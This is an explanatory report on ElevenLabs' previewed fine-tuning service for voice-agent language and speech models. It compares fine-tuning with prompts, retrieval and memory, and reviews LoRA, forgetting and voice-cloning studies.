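# ElevenLabs' Fine-Tuning Offering for Speech and Agent Models, November 2026

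## What ElevenLabs announced, and the parts of a voice agent

ElevenLabs makes artificial voices and, increasingly, software that lets businesses use them on phone calls. Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded the company in London in 2022. Its first product was a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. It now also sells speech-to-text (STT) models, which transcribe speech, and ElevenAgents, a platform for building voice agents. A voice agent is a system that holds a spoken conversation and can use connected tools, for example to look up an order or book an appointment.

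At ElevenLabs' summit in New York on 11 November 2026, chief executive Staniszewski said the company would help businesses fine-tune some of the models inside their agents. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data. Unlike giving the model new instructions, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The announcement was a preview, and the service was not yet on sale. Staniszewski promised it for "the coming months".

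### The offer

Murphy (2026) wrote up the keynote for the company's blog in *Building the interaction layer for AI*. He says the offering covers "certain open-source language models" and "ElevenLabs voice models". A language model generates the text of an agent's replies. By "open-source" ElevenLabs appears to mean what others call open-weight, a model whose weights anyone may download and train further.

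The business provides data from its live deployments. Murphy does not specify the data, but recordings, transcripts and some record of how each conversation ended are the obvious candidates. The business also picks the measure it wants to improve. Murphy's examples are reliability and the customer satisfaction score (CSAT), which summarizes customers' ratings after an interaction. ElevenLabs' researchers then help turn the data into a fine-tuned model, so the offering as described is closer to a consulting project than a self-service tool. Staniszewski's stated reason was that AI will not deal well with people until it reflects "what makes people and businesses distinctive".

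Murphy also said in the keynote that businesses could keep optimizing with each new interaction, and likened this to every company having its own reinforcement-learning stack. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. RL would fit the talk of picking a measure, since a satisfaction rating can serve as a score. But he did not say whether ElevenLabs will use RL, for which of the two kinds of model, or how often it would retrain them.

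ElevenLabs may already do some of this. In late September, it described engineers and researchers who work with customers to "refine our models and agents for their specific conditions" (ElevenLabs, 2026). "Refine" could mean anything from retraining a speech model to rewriting an agent's instructions. The November announcement specifies fine-tuning and extends the work to language models made by other developers.

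### One phone call, step by step

An example call helps show what fine-tuning could change. Suppose a woman phones her insurer, and an agent built on ElevenAgents answers. She says she wants to renew her policy and that she has moved house.

The first step is to turn the caller's speech into text. ElevenLabs' models for this are called Scribe. The newest are Scribe v3, for recordings, and Scribe v3 Live, which transcribes as the person speaks. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices, dates their release to 9 November, two days before the summit. ElevenLabs reports that Scribe v3 makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 on FLEURS, a public test set that covers 102 languages. The reduction is relative, so if Scribe v2 got ten words in a hundred wrong, Scribe v3 would get about seven wrong. FLEURS consists of sentences that people read aloud, which are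 easier to transcribe than a caller on a bad line giving her new street name.

Meanwhile, the agent has to determine whether she has finished speaking. This is hard because people pause mid-sentence, for example to find a policy number. An agent that treats every silence as the end of a turn will keep talking over them, but one that waits too long will seem slow or unresponsive. ElevenLabs uses its own separate turn-taking model for this and lets developers choose between two versions of it for each agent.

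Once the caller seems to be done, the software builds a request for the language model. According to ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgents orchestration engine*, every request includes the conversation so far, passages retrieved from the company's documents, and the tools the agent may use. For the insurance call, the documents might include the rules on changes of address, and the tools might include one that fetches her policy and another that updates it. The language model can call a tool, receive the result, and then write its reply. The business can choose from the language models ElevenLabs offers or connect one of its own.

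The language model takes time to answer, and ElevenLabs partly shortens the wait that callers notice by predicting when they will stop speaking. The drawback is that the software sometimes sends the language model more than one request in a single turn.

A TTS model reads the text reply aloud in a voice the insurer has chosen from a library of more than 10,000, by ElevenLabs' count. The caller then answers, and the process repeats. She may also interrupt the agent mid-sentence, and ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenAgents?* says the platform has built-in handling for interruptions.

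Mistakes in one part of this chain carry into the later parts. If Scribe gets the street name wrong, the language model will use the wrong address and the TTS model will read it back, even if both otherwise work well. Better training of those later parts does little to fix this, though it might teach the language model to confirm the address with the caller. Perfect transcription, in turn, doesn't help if the language model gets the renewal rules wrong. It therefore matters a good deal which parts a customer can fine-tune.

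### Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo

ElevenLabs has its longest record in the speaking end of the chain, and it replaced its top text-to-speech models six weeks before the summit. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) presented two versions on 28 September in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. Eleven v4 is more expressive and suits audiobooks, advertisements and dialogue between several characters. Eleven v4 Turbo uses the same technology but responds faster, and ElevenLabs designed it to work with ElevenAgents. Both generate speech in more than 90 languages.

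Delay is the key measure for a phone agent. ElevenLabs reports that v4 Turbo has a median inference latency (the time the model itself spends computing) of about 100 milliseconds and a median time to first speech of about 150. In the company's own comparison, competing models took between 262 and 814 milliseconds. Staniszewski and Dabkowski add that the 100-millisecond figure is shorter than the average pause between two people talking. That comparison makes a phone call sound a little faster than it is, because the caller also waits for the agent to detect that she has finished speaking and for the language model to generate some text before the TTS model can start.

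The company reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranks Eleven v4 first, and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind head-to-head tests. Both claims come from the seller, and they concern how the speech sounds to a listener. They don't show whether an insurer's callers get their policies renewed, which is the kind of result a business would presumably want from fine-tuning on its own calls.

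### Which parts the announcement covers

Set against the steps of the call, the November offer looks like this:

| Part of the agent | What ElevenLabs supplies | Does the fine-tuning offer cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text | Scribe models | Unclear |
| Turn-taking | Its own turn-taking model | No sign of it |
| Language model | A choice of models, or the customer's own | Yes, for certain open-weight models |
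| Text-to-speech | Eleven v4 Turbo and others | Yes |

ElevenLabs probably limits language-model fine-tuning to open-weight models because training a model further requires access to its weights, which the developers of most leading models keep private. ElevenLabs could fine-tune a closed model only if its owner sold that as a service. An insurer whose agent now runs on a closed model would therefore probably have to switch to an open-weight one to take up the offer, which the announcement doesn't mention. The insurer would then need to know whether the fine-tuned model beats the closed model it gave up, a much harder test than beating the same open-weight model before training.

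ElevenAgents also runs text chat agents, which don't use the speech models. For a company that mostly serves its customers in writing, only the language model part of the offer matters.

A buyer should ask about the unclear row, because "ElevenLabs voice models" could mean only the models that produce a voice, or every model that deals with voice, including Scribe. In the September post on Eleven v4, Staniszewski and Dabkowski use "voice models" for models that generate speech, which suggests the narrower reading. Murphy's account suggests the broader one. He opens the passage on fine-tuning with transcription, using ElevenLabs' own medical version of Scribe as the example of a model fitted to an industry, and then says businesses should be able to go further and fit models to their own company. It would be odd to lead with transcription if the offering excluded it. He also writes of fine-tuning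 the models that power a customer's live deployments, and Scribe is one of those models in a voice agent.

ElevenLabs' documentation adds to the ambiguity because it already describes the STT model inside ElevenAgents as "fine-tuned", which seems to mean that ElevenLabs tuned it for all customers alike. The summit page has no transcript of the New York keynote, only a short description about how people and AI should work together, which doesn't mention fine-tuning. The question was still open in early December 2026. The broad reading seems slightly more natural in context, but the wording does not commit ElevenLabs to it. A hospital or bank whose main trouble is misheard terms should get an answer before planning around the service.

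For turn-taking, Staniszewski previewed Interaction Engine, a system that will manage the rhythm of a conversation and pick a language model for each part of it. Murphy presents it as a product that ElevenLabs builds, not one that customers train.

### Why a speech company is doing this

ElevenLabs' customers have changed. In September ElevenLabs (2026) said that large organizations accounted for 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. Announcing a new head of sales the same month, ElevenLabs (2026) quoted Staniszewski as saying that most of the business now comes from helping large companies streamline their operations and build new customer experiences. An insurer with a call center needs more than the good voice that someone narrating an audiobook wants. Its calls must also end well, use its vocabulary and follow its rules, and a general-purpose model only partly meets those needs.

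ElevenLabs' growth is also concentrated in agents. The company says its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, and that ElevenAgents' annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its ongoing contracts) has more than tripled over the same period. Investors' valuations of the company reflect this growth. An employee share sale in September valued ElevenLabs at $22 billion. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that, by late November, the company was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation and had annual recurring revenue of $700 million across all its products.

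*ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) framed the company's problem as surviving competition from the firms whose models it pays to use. OpenAI, for example, competes with ElevenLabs and also makes the kind of language model an agent needs. ElevenLabs often says it owns the full stack, meaning that it builds the models, the platform and the finished agents together, but the language model has been the exception. Fine-tuning open-weight models would partly fill that gap. It would also give customers a reason to stay, since an insurer that has spent months improving a model on its own calls is less likely to move to another supplier. Staniszewski instead describes fine-tuning as "one of the best ways to make your data work for you", and it could both help customers use their data and keep them with ElevenLabs.

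Labor could hold the plan back. ElevenLabs had about 800 employees in September, and only some of them are researchers. If each project needs researchers' time, the service will reach few customers at first, probably the largest ones.

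## How fine-tuning differs from prompts, documents and memory

An insurer using ElevenAgents can change how its phone agent behaves without training a model. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, upload documents, pass in facts about the caller or switch to another language model. These changes are quick and fairly cheap, so fine-tuning is justified only for things they do badly.

### Changing the input or changing the weights

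A language model uses its input and its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. Instructions and documents change the input, so they work only as long as the software keeps including them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the model uses in every computation, so it affects every later output of that model, including answers on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

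*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompting as a way to adapt a model's behavior without updating its parameters, or weights. A prompt can contain just an instruction or add a few worked examples, and results can depend a good deal on the choice and order of examples. With retrieval, software searches a company's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. ElevenLabs offers both prompting and retrieval in ElevenAgents, along with variables that a business can set for each conversation.

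Memory, which ElevenLabs announced at the November summit, also seems to work through the model's input. Murphy describes a structured record that the agent writes after each conversation and updates when the same customer logs in again. It holds details that the company's customer database has no field for. In his example, a phone subscriber mentions that he is moving in March, and when he calls in April the agent asks whether to transfer his service to the new address. Murphy doesn't explain how the record reaches the language model, but adding it to the input is the obvious way. If so, deleting the record would remove its effect on later calls, whereas removing something a model learned in training is much harder.

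Interaction Engine doesn't change the weights either, since it only chooses between models. A cheap model might identify what the caller wants, and a frontier model might take over for a complicated claim. Interaction Engine could work well with fine-tuning. According to ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine*, the platform already uses several models at different stages, including some open-source ones that ElevenLabs hosts. If customers could add their own fine-tuned models, the insurer could use one without giving up its closed model entirely. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it will allow this.

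| Means | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model's input | On sale |
| Retrieved documents | The model's input | On sale |
| Per-conversation variables | The model's input | On sale |
| Memory | Probably the model's input | Announced |
| Interaction Engine | Which model receives the input | Previewed |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Previewed |

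### Learning from examples

The simplest way to fine-tune a language model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate examples. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as one of three methods for making a raw language model useful, along with reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences between answers.

Each example pairs an input with a desired output. For the insurer, the input might be a conversation up to a certain moment, and the desired output what a good employee said next. Training tries to lower a number called the loss:

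loss = −log p(desired output | input)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the desired output, given the input. For a whole sentence, the loss is the sum of −log p over its tokens, with each token predicted from the input and the tokens before it. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 5%, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 60% it adds about 0.5, and at 100% it adds nothing. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

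The loss measures only how well the model predicts the examples. If an employee gave a caller wrong information and that call is in the training data, the model will learn to give it too. Choosing the examples is therefore a large part of the work, which is presumably one reason ElevenLabs offers its researchers' help.

### LoRA and the cost of one model per customer

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that updating every weight usually takes about ten times as many AI chips as running the same model, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight. This training also produces a complete new copy of the model, so a supplier with a hundred customers would have to store and run a hundred copies.

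Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), avoids most of this cost. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. Training only has to set the 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 entries of B and A, which is 0.78% of the number in W. This limits the form the correction can take, because each of its 4096 rows has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a constant. B starts out as all zeros, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly like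 the original.

Engineers call the trained matrices an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion trainable weights at rank 256 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The number grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 16 it would be about 44 million. At two bytes per weight, that is roughly 90 megabytes per customer, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. One server can hold the original model and many adapters, and answer several customers' requests together. Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026), in *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, served adapters of up to rank 16 this way and limited the added delay to 2 milliseconds per output token, which a caller would hardly notice.

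LoRA can provide these savings without reducing quality. Thinking Machines Lab found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. One company's selected conversations would probably count as small by that standard. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these experiments, LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, so the bigger savings are in memory and storage.

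ElevenLabs has not said which method it will use. LoRA would suit a service for many customers, but full fine-tuning could also be affordable for a few very large customers.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so training on narrow data can damage abilities that the data doesn't exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) traces the idea to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and explains it as new training overwriting associations the model learned earlier. A model trained on thousands of renewal calls might get better at renewals but worse at reading a table or answering in French.

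LoRA reduces forgetting, but it can also limit how much a model learns. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained BERT-base, a small and old language model, on one language task after another and measured how far its accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. The average drop was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model had learned less. BERT is too different from today's models for the exact figures to carry over, but the trade-off seems to be general. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a basic difficulty of LoRA methods in both language and image tasks.

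The amount and mix of data matter too. *FFT*, AWS's documentation page on full fine-tuning, warns of forgetting when the dataset is small. Nair and colleagues built a system that turns a plain-language request, such as one for a daily weather email, into an automated workflow. To fit a model to a single customer, they added 64 examples for that customer to about 68,000 general ones and trained on the whole set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the generated and correct workflows rose from 0.06 to 0.53 for that customer, while the general score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. With 12 customer examples, the customer's score was just 0.07.

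This is encouraging for a service meant to tune models for each customer, but the customer's test had only 12 items. The general test also consisted of workflow requests, so it couldn't measure whether the model had become worse at other tasks. The insurer would need to run a broader test before and after training that covers its agent's other tasks.

### Five requests

Suppose the insurer's call center, or a retailer's, brings ElevenLabs five complaints about its agent.

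Murphy gives "EBITDA", a measure of company earnings, as an example of industry vocabulary. If an agent gets only that term wrong, a vocabulary list supplied with the audio may be enough. Fine-tuning the speech-to-text model makes more sense if the agent gets thousands of terms wrong, or if it makes errors because of how a company's callers speak, which a word list can't describe.

If the agent quotes a returns policy that changed yesterday, the right fix is an updated document. The company can replace the old file at once, and the next caller gets the new rule. Training takes longer and may not get exact details right, such as a 30-day limit. Nair and colleagues likewise recommend retrieval for fast-changing subjects and warn that fine-tuned models can quickly become outdated. Fine-tuning could even make the problem worse, because a model trained on last year's calls, in which hundreds of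 employees stated the old policy, may repeat that policy even when the new one is in its input.

If an agent keeps greeting a regular caller in English when she prefers Spanish, the fix is Memory, or a per-conversation variable if the company already has her preference on file. Training a shared model on a fact about one person would be wasteful, and the agent would still need to identify her on each call. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing adapters trained on other people's data with retrieval of a user's own records on seven personalization tasks. The adapter alone beat retrieval alone on six of them. The exception was guessing which of two papers a researcher had cited, where the only clue was that researcher's past work. On that task the adapter alone scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and adding the records raised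 the score to 71.6%. The combination did best on all seven tasks, so a business can use both.

A company that wants its agent to sound like an actor it has hired needs to give the model recordings, because written instructions can ask for a warm or brisk delivery but can't specify one person's voice. ElevenLabs already sells voice imitation in two forms, one that gives the model a short sample as input and one that fine-tunes it on a longer recording. Fine-tuning is probably worth the effort for a voice that will represent a company for years.

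Lastly, the agent hands callers over to a human too late. The company can write simple rules into the instructions, such as transferring anyone who asks for a person, but other reasons for a transfer are harder to put into words. An experienced employee notices that a caller has explained the same thing three times, or that a claim seems odd. A company may have thousands of recorded examples of such judgments, and supervised fine-tuning can teach the model from them without anyone having to state the rule. Of the five requests, this is the best case for fine-tuning the language model.

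### Studies of business tasks

Two studies from 2026 tested judgments of this kind. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky) looked at when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. If a customer has just heard about two credit cards and asks about the rewards of "this credit card", the assistant should ask which one she means. It can answer directly when someone who has already said which division she works in asks about the hours of "this division".

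The three IBM researchers trained a LoRA adapter for a model with 3 billion weights on 3,509 examples, and the trained model correctly judged 96.6% of 383 other examples. Without the adapter, the same model got 64.8% using written rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.1% using the same rules. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.3% of the truly ambiguous questions, but it also asked for clarification on about half of those that only looked ambiguous. A phone agent that did this would keep asking callers for information they had already given. The test somewhat favors the trained model, because its training examples came from the same process as the test examples, while the other models had only the rules. Still, an adapter for a similar small model kept its lead on questions about banking and telecoms, which its training had not covered.

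*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on records of what human operators did in live customer support chats at T-Tech. The model was trained to predict the next step, such as opening a procedure, sending a message or transferring the chat. It picked the right type of action 79.15% of the time, compared with 47.78% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models that were not fine-tuned. But the prompts for those models did not spell out the company's procedures, because the researchers judged that writing them all down would take an enormous effort. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning beats prompts that leave out the procedures. It also shows why a company might prefer fine-tuning if most of its procedures exist only in its employees'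 habits.

Borovkov and colleagues trained a second model, which they call a critic, to decide when a human should take over. They trained it on cases where operators had accepted or rejected a suggested action. The critic scores each proposed action that would affect the customer, and a person takes over when the score falls below a threshold. In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the whole system cut operators' active time per customer by 39% with no significant change in the quality of the outcome. The comparison group had human operators and no automation, so the trial can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of automation itself.

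Fine-tuning can also make an agent faster by letting a small model do the work of a large one. In the workflow study, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 with a median response time of 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.70 and 13.0 seconds for GPT-4 with retrieval. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would respond faster and score closer to the fine-tuned model or above it. But speed matters more in a phone call than in most uses, so a business might accept a fine-tuned small model that only matches a larger one in quality.

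Other companies have improved their agents considerably without fine-tuning. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports higher customer satisfaction from five deployed support agents after work on prompts and evaluation, and leaves fine-tuning for later. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tested versions of its support agents on simulated customers. In a live test, the improvements raised its transactional net promoter score, which measures whether customers would recommend the company after an interaction, by 36.69 points. Most deployed agents also seem to run on models that haven't been fine-tuned. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 14 of 20 case studies involved no change to the weights. An insurer that hasn't yet worked hard on its prompts should probably do that first, and then compare any fine-tuned model with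 the improved agent.

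## Customizing a voice and its speaking style

ElevenLabs already sells one kind of fine-tuning, Professional Voice Cloning (PVC), which trains its text-to-speech models further on recordings of one speaker. Customers can order it on the website without a researcher's help. PVC is the company's closest existing product to what it promises for voices in the November plan, so it gives buyers some idea of what to expect.

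### Two ways to clone a voice

With Instant Voice Cloning (IVC), ElevenLabs' quicker product, the customer uploads a minute or two of speech, and the model takes that sample as an extra input whenever it generates audio. The model's weights don't change, so the sample works much like a prompt and the clone is ready at once. Professional Voice Cloning (PVC) needs far more audio and changes the weights. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes the two as fundamentally different methods.

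The difference matters most when the text calls for something the sample doesn't contain. Two minutes of calm narration give the model little evidence of how the speaker sounds when worried or in a hurry, so it infers this from the voices in its original training data. ElevenLabs calls this an "educated guess". The guess is good for many voices but poor for very unusual ones and for accents that were rare in that data. PVC can learn more of the speaker's own habits. ElevenLabs says the results are more consistent across kinds of speech and convey emotion better, though it gives no figures.

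Bad recordings are also harder to fix with PVC. The model learns the noise along with the voice, so removing it requires retraining. Noise in an IVC sample affects the output too, but the customer can replace the sample in a minute.

### Making a Professional Voice Clone

Suppose a manager at the insurer wants the phone agent to speak in her own voice. She starts by uploading recordings or recording herself on the website, which has sample scripts for narration, conversation and advertising. ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* lists 30 minutes of audio as the minimum and two to three hours as ideal. The recordings must be of speech because the feature doesn't support singing.

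Next she can clean the audio. ElevenLabs' software removes background noise and can separate her voice from other people's, which helps if the recordings come from meetings. But separation leaves faint distortions that the model learns, so a clean recording of her alone is better.

She then has to verify her voice by reading lines aloud into her microphone. ElevenLabs advises using the same equipment and tone as in the recordings, since a mismatch can make the check fail. If she runs out of attempts, she can wait 24 hours or ask the support team to reset them.

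The voice then joins a queue, and when a slot opens, the system builds a dataset and starts training. ElevenLabs' documentation gives inconsistent estimates of how long this takes: 3 to 6 hours in one answer, 6 to 24 hours after the slot opens in another, and minutes in the technical explanation of cloning. A business should probably allow a day. ElevenLabs emails the manager when the voice is ready, and she can use it with Eleven v4 Turbo in a phone agent.

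A clone's owner may have to repeat the training later, because each text-to-speech model has its own weights and a clone trained for one model needs new training for the next. ElevenLabs trains most clones on v4 automatically, and owners of the rest can start the process by clicking a plus sign beside the model's name. The company warns that a clone may sound substantially different on v4 than on v3, and suggests that customers compare the two on their own material. Version 3 became publicly available in March 2026, and v4 followed in September. ElevenLabs' *Best practices* warns that professional voice clones may sound worse on v3 than on earlier models, so owners who moved to v3 before v4 came out risked a drop in quality.

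Anything a company trains under the November plan will presumably have the same problem. Each time ElevenLabs replaces the underlying model, the company will have to retrain or keep using the old model while other customers switch to the new one.

### Whose voice it is and how it speaks

A voice's identity is its timbre (the color of the voice) and accent, which let a caller recognize the speaker. Style is how the speaker delivers a particular line, such as briskly or with sympathy. A clone learns both from the same recordings, which is why ElevenLabs recommends keeping to one style. If someone records two hours of a novel, the agent will read insurance terms in the same narrating style, and if she often says "um", the agent will too. She can't change the clone's accent or tone afterwards without changing the recordings. The choice of recording style matters more with v4, which captures it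 more closely than earlier models.

Clone Strength, a slider for PVC voices on v4, controls how closely the output follows the recordings. Low values smooth the voice slightly and leave more room for different deliveries, while high values keep more of the speaker's own performance. ElevenLabs recommends 0%, the least faithful setting, for most uses and 50% for unusual accents or other distinctive traits. It doesn't explain what the slider changes inside the model.

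Customers control style in v4 mainly by writing directions into the text. A bracketed tag such as [whispers], [sighs] or [excited] affects how the words around it are spoken, and a longer description can set the mood of a whole line. Tags can also add an accent or a sound effect. Capital letters add emphasis, and an ellipsis adds a pause. For a difficult name, customers can write the pronunciation between slashes in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say v4 follows these directions more accurately than earlier models while still sounding like the same speaker.

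The training recordings still limit what tags can do. According to ElevenLabs, a voice trained without any whispering should be able to follow [whispers], but less reliably than one trained with it. The model can also mistake a direction for a sound effect. The company advises customers to test the tags they need with their chosen voice.

In exchange, version 4 drops the Style and Speed settings, though it keeps Stability and Similarity. It also drops support for Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a standard set of codes for pauses, speed and pitch. Limebear's *What are Audio Tags?* lists replacements, such as [pause] for a timed break and [rushed] for faster speech. These tags are easier to write but less exact. SSML could specify a one-second pause, and the Speed setting could slow a voice to 0.7 times its normal pace, whereas [slowly] leaves the pace to the model. An insurer whose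 agent reads out claim numbers should test the tags before moving to version 4.

In a phone agent, the language model would presumably have to write the tags along with its reply. If the agent sounds cheerful while refusing a claim, the cause could be a tag the language model left out rather than a voice that can't sound apologetic.

Training can also separate speaking style from a speaker's identity. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a Chinese speech model with a separate LoRA adapter for each emotion. Each training example paired a sample of a speaker with an emotional recording as the target, so the adapter learned the change in emotion while the sample supplied the voice. When the sample already had the target emotion, the model relied on it too much and the adapter gave less control. Neutral samples gave the most expressive results.

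### How fine-tuning compares with a short sample

Most of the evidence comes from open models, so it bears on ElevenLabs' method more than on its product. Researchers usually report two measures. For speaker similarity, software turns each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, and then compares two such lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The second measure, word error rate (WER), is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. For synthetic speech, researchers transcribe the audio with a speech-to-text model and compare the transcript with the text the voice was meant to read.

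*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of PVC. Purwar and Choudhary trained LoRA adapters on 3.5 to 18.5 hours of audiobook recordings from each of six speakers. Similarity rose for all six, though for one only from 0.450 to 0.455.

Sound quality was less predictable. In Purwar and Choudhary's main comparison, an automatic score from 1 to 5 rose by 0.42 for one speaker and fell by 0.41 for another. The two speakers with clear drops had the most audio. Purwar and Choudhary blame recordings that were too uniform in loudness and quality, but the three speakers with more uniform recordings all came from one audiobook collection and the other three from another, so some other difference between the collections could be responsible. Another of their tables shows quality gains for all six speakers. For the speaker with the largest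 drop, whose sample was noisy, fine-tuning made the noise worse. This finding seems more reliable because it fits ElevenLabs' own warnings. They also found that the training loss kept falling while quality declined, so somebody has to listen to a model's output before accepting it.

More audio doesn't help if it is uneven. In *LoRP-TTS*, Bondaruk and Kubiak (2025) trained on about two hours of a Polish cartoon character's speech, recorded in varying conditions and tones, and got worse results than from one clip of about three seconds. Across several datasets, training on a single recording raised similarity by up to 30 percentage points. But when the recordings are consistent, more audio does seem to help. *ZeSTA* (2026) reports higher similarity from a speaker's full set of recordings than from a tenth of it.

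Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Targets*, also trained on a single recording per speaker, but ordinary fine-tuning failed badly. Their model generates speech one small piece at a time, as a language model generates text. During training, the model learned that speech ends where the recording ends. When the researchers later supplied the same recording as a sample, the model often stopped immediately and produced silence. Bondaruk and Kubiak's model processes a whole stretch of audio at once, which is probably why it didn't have this problem.

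Reinforcement learning solved the problem. For each sentence the model produced eight versions, and the software scored each by its similarity to the speaker. Training then made a version more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

The model had no single recording to memorize because it learned from its own attempts at many sentences. Listeners rated the speech's naturalness at 3.42 out of 5 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.87 after reinforcement learning and 3.83 with the sample alone. The last two ratings are too close to tell apart, so compared with using the sample alone, reinforcement learning made the voice more similar but not measurably more natural. Each reinforcement learning step took 45 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

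Accents are the clearest case for changing a model's weights. In *Singlish, Can or Not?*, Kukanov and Chai (2026) found that two leading models, Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3, copied the timbre of Singaporean speakers from a short sample but shifted the accent toward generic English. They fine-tuned both models on roughly 34 hours of speech from 50 speakers. Chatterbox's score on a measure of accent similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.64, while CosyVoice 3 started higher and gained less.

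| Study | Training audio | Similarity, sample only | Similarity, fine-tuned | WER, sample only | WER, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purwar and Choudhary, one speaker | 3.5 hours | 0.732 | 0.818 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Park and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning | One recording per speaker | 0.574 | 0.536 | 3.7% | 18.2% |
| Park and colleagues, reinforcement learning | One recording per speaker, plus text | 0.574 | 0.647 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
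| Kukanov and Chai, Chatterbox | About 34 hours, 50 speakers | 0.604 | 0.695 | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| Kukanov and Chai, CosyVoice 3 | About 34 hours, 50 speakers | 0.658 | 0.674 | 19.2% | 14.7% |

The studies measured similarity in different ways, so comparisons across rows mean little. Chatterbox's higher WER is also less bad than it looks, because part of the increase may come from the voice sounding more Singaporean. The speech-to-text model got 17.3% of words wrong even on real recordings of the same speakers.

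Cloning from a sample has improved quickly, which weakens the case for fine-tuning an ordinary voice. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes older models that struggled to match a speaker from one sample but improved significantly with one to three hours of training audio, about the range that PVC uses. Newer models did far better from the sample alone. In May 2025, voices MiniMax cloned from samples narrowly led a public ranking of listeners' preferences. Those listeners judged how good the speech sounded, but a company that wants a particular person's voice also needs it to sound like that person. IVC takes minutes to try, so it makes sense to start there and pay for PVC if the clone loses the voice's accent or character.

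### What training on a company's data could add

ElevenLabs hasn't explained how fine-tuning its voice models for a business would differ from PVC. What follows is inference from other groups' work.

PVC fits a model to one person, but a business might want all its voices to share a manner of speaking. Kukanov and Chai's result suggests this is possible. They also tested Chatterbox on 42 Singaporeans whose speech it had never trained on, and accent similarity still rose from 0.47 to 0.56. A regional insurer could perhaps train a model on local speech once and then use it with several voices. One model can also reproduce several specific voices, with some loss of likeness. When Purwar and Choudhary trained a shared model on all six of their speakers, with 11–22% of the audio per person, its similarity scores came within 9% of those of the dedicated models.

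Company-level training could also make a brand voice easier to direct. *Poly-InstructTTS* (2026) used 200 hours of speech from ten speakers, together with expressive speech from other people, to teach a model to follow written style instructions in those ten voices. At about 20 hours per speaker, that is far more audio than PVC requires, and recording it would be a sizable project.

Better still, the voice might suit its delivery to the text without instructions. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that training a model on preferences between different readings made its delivery suit the text and depend less on the style of the sample, which listening tests confirmed. For example, an insurer could have its staff choose the better of two readings of a refusal letter and train a model on their choices.

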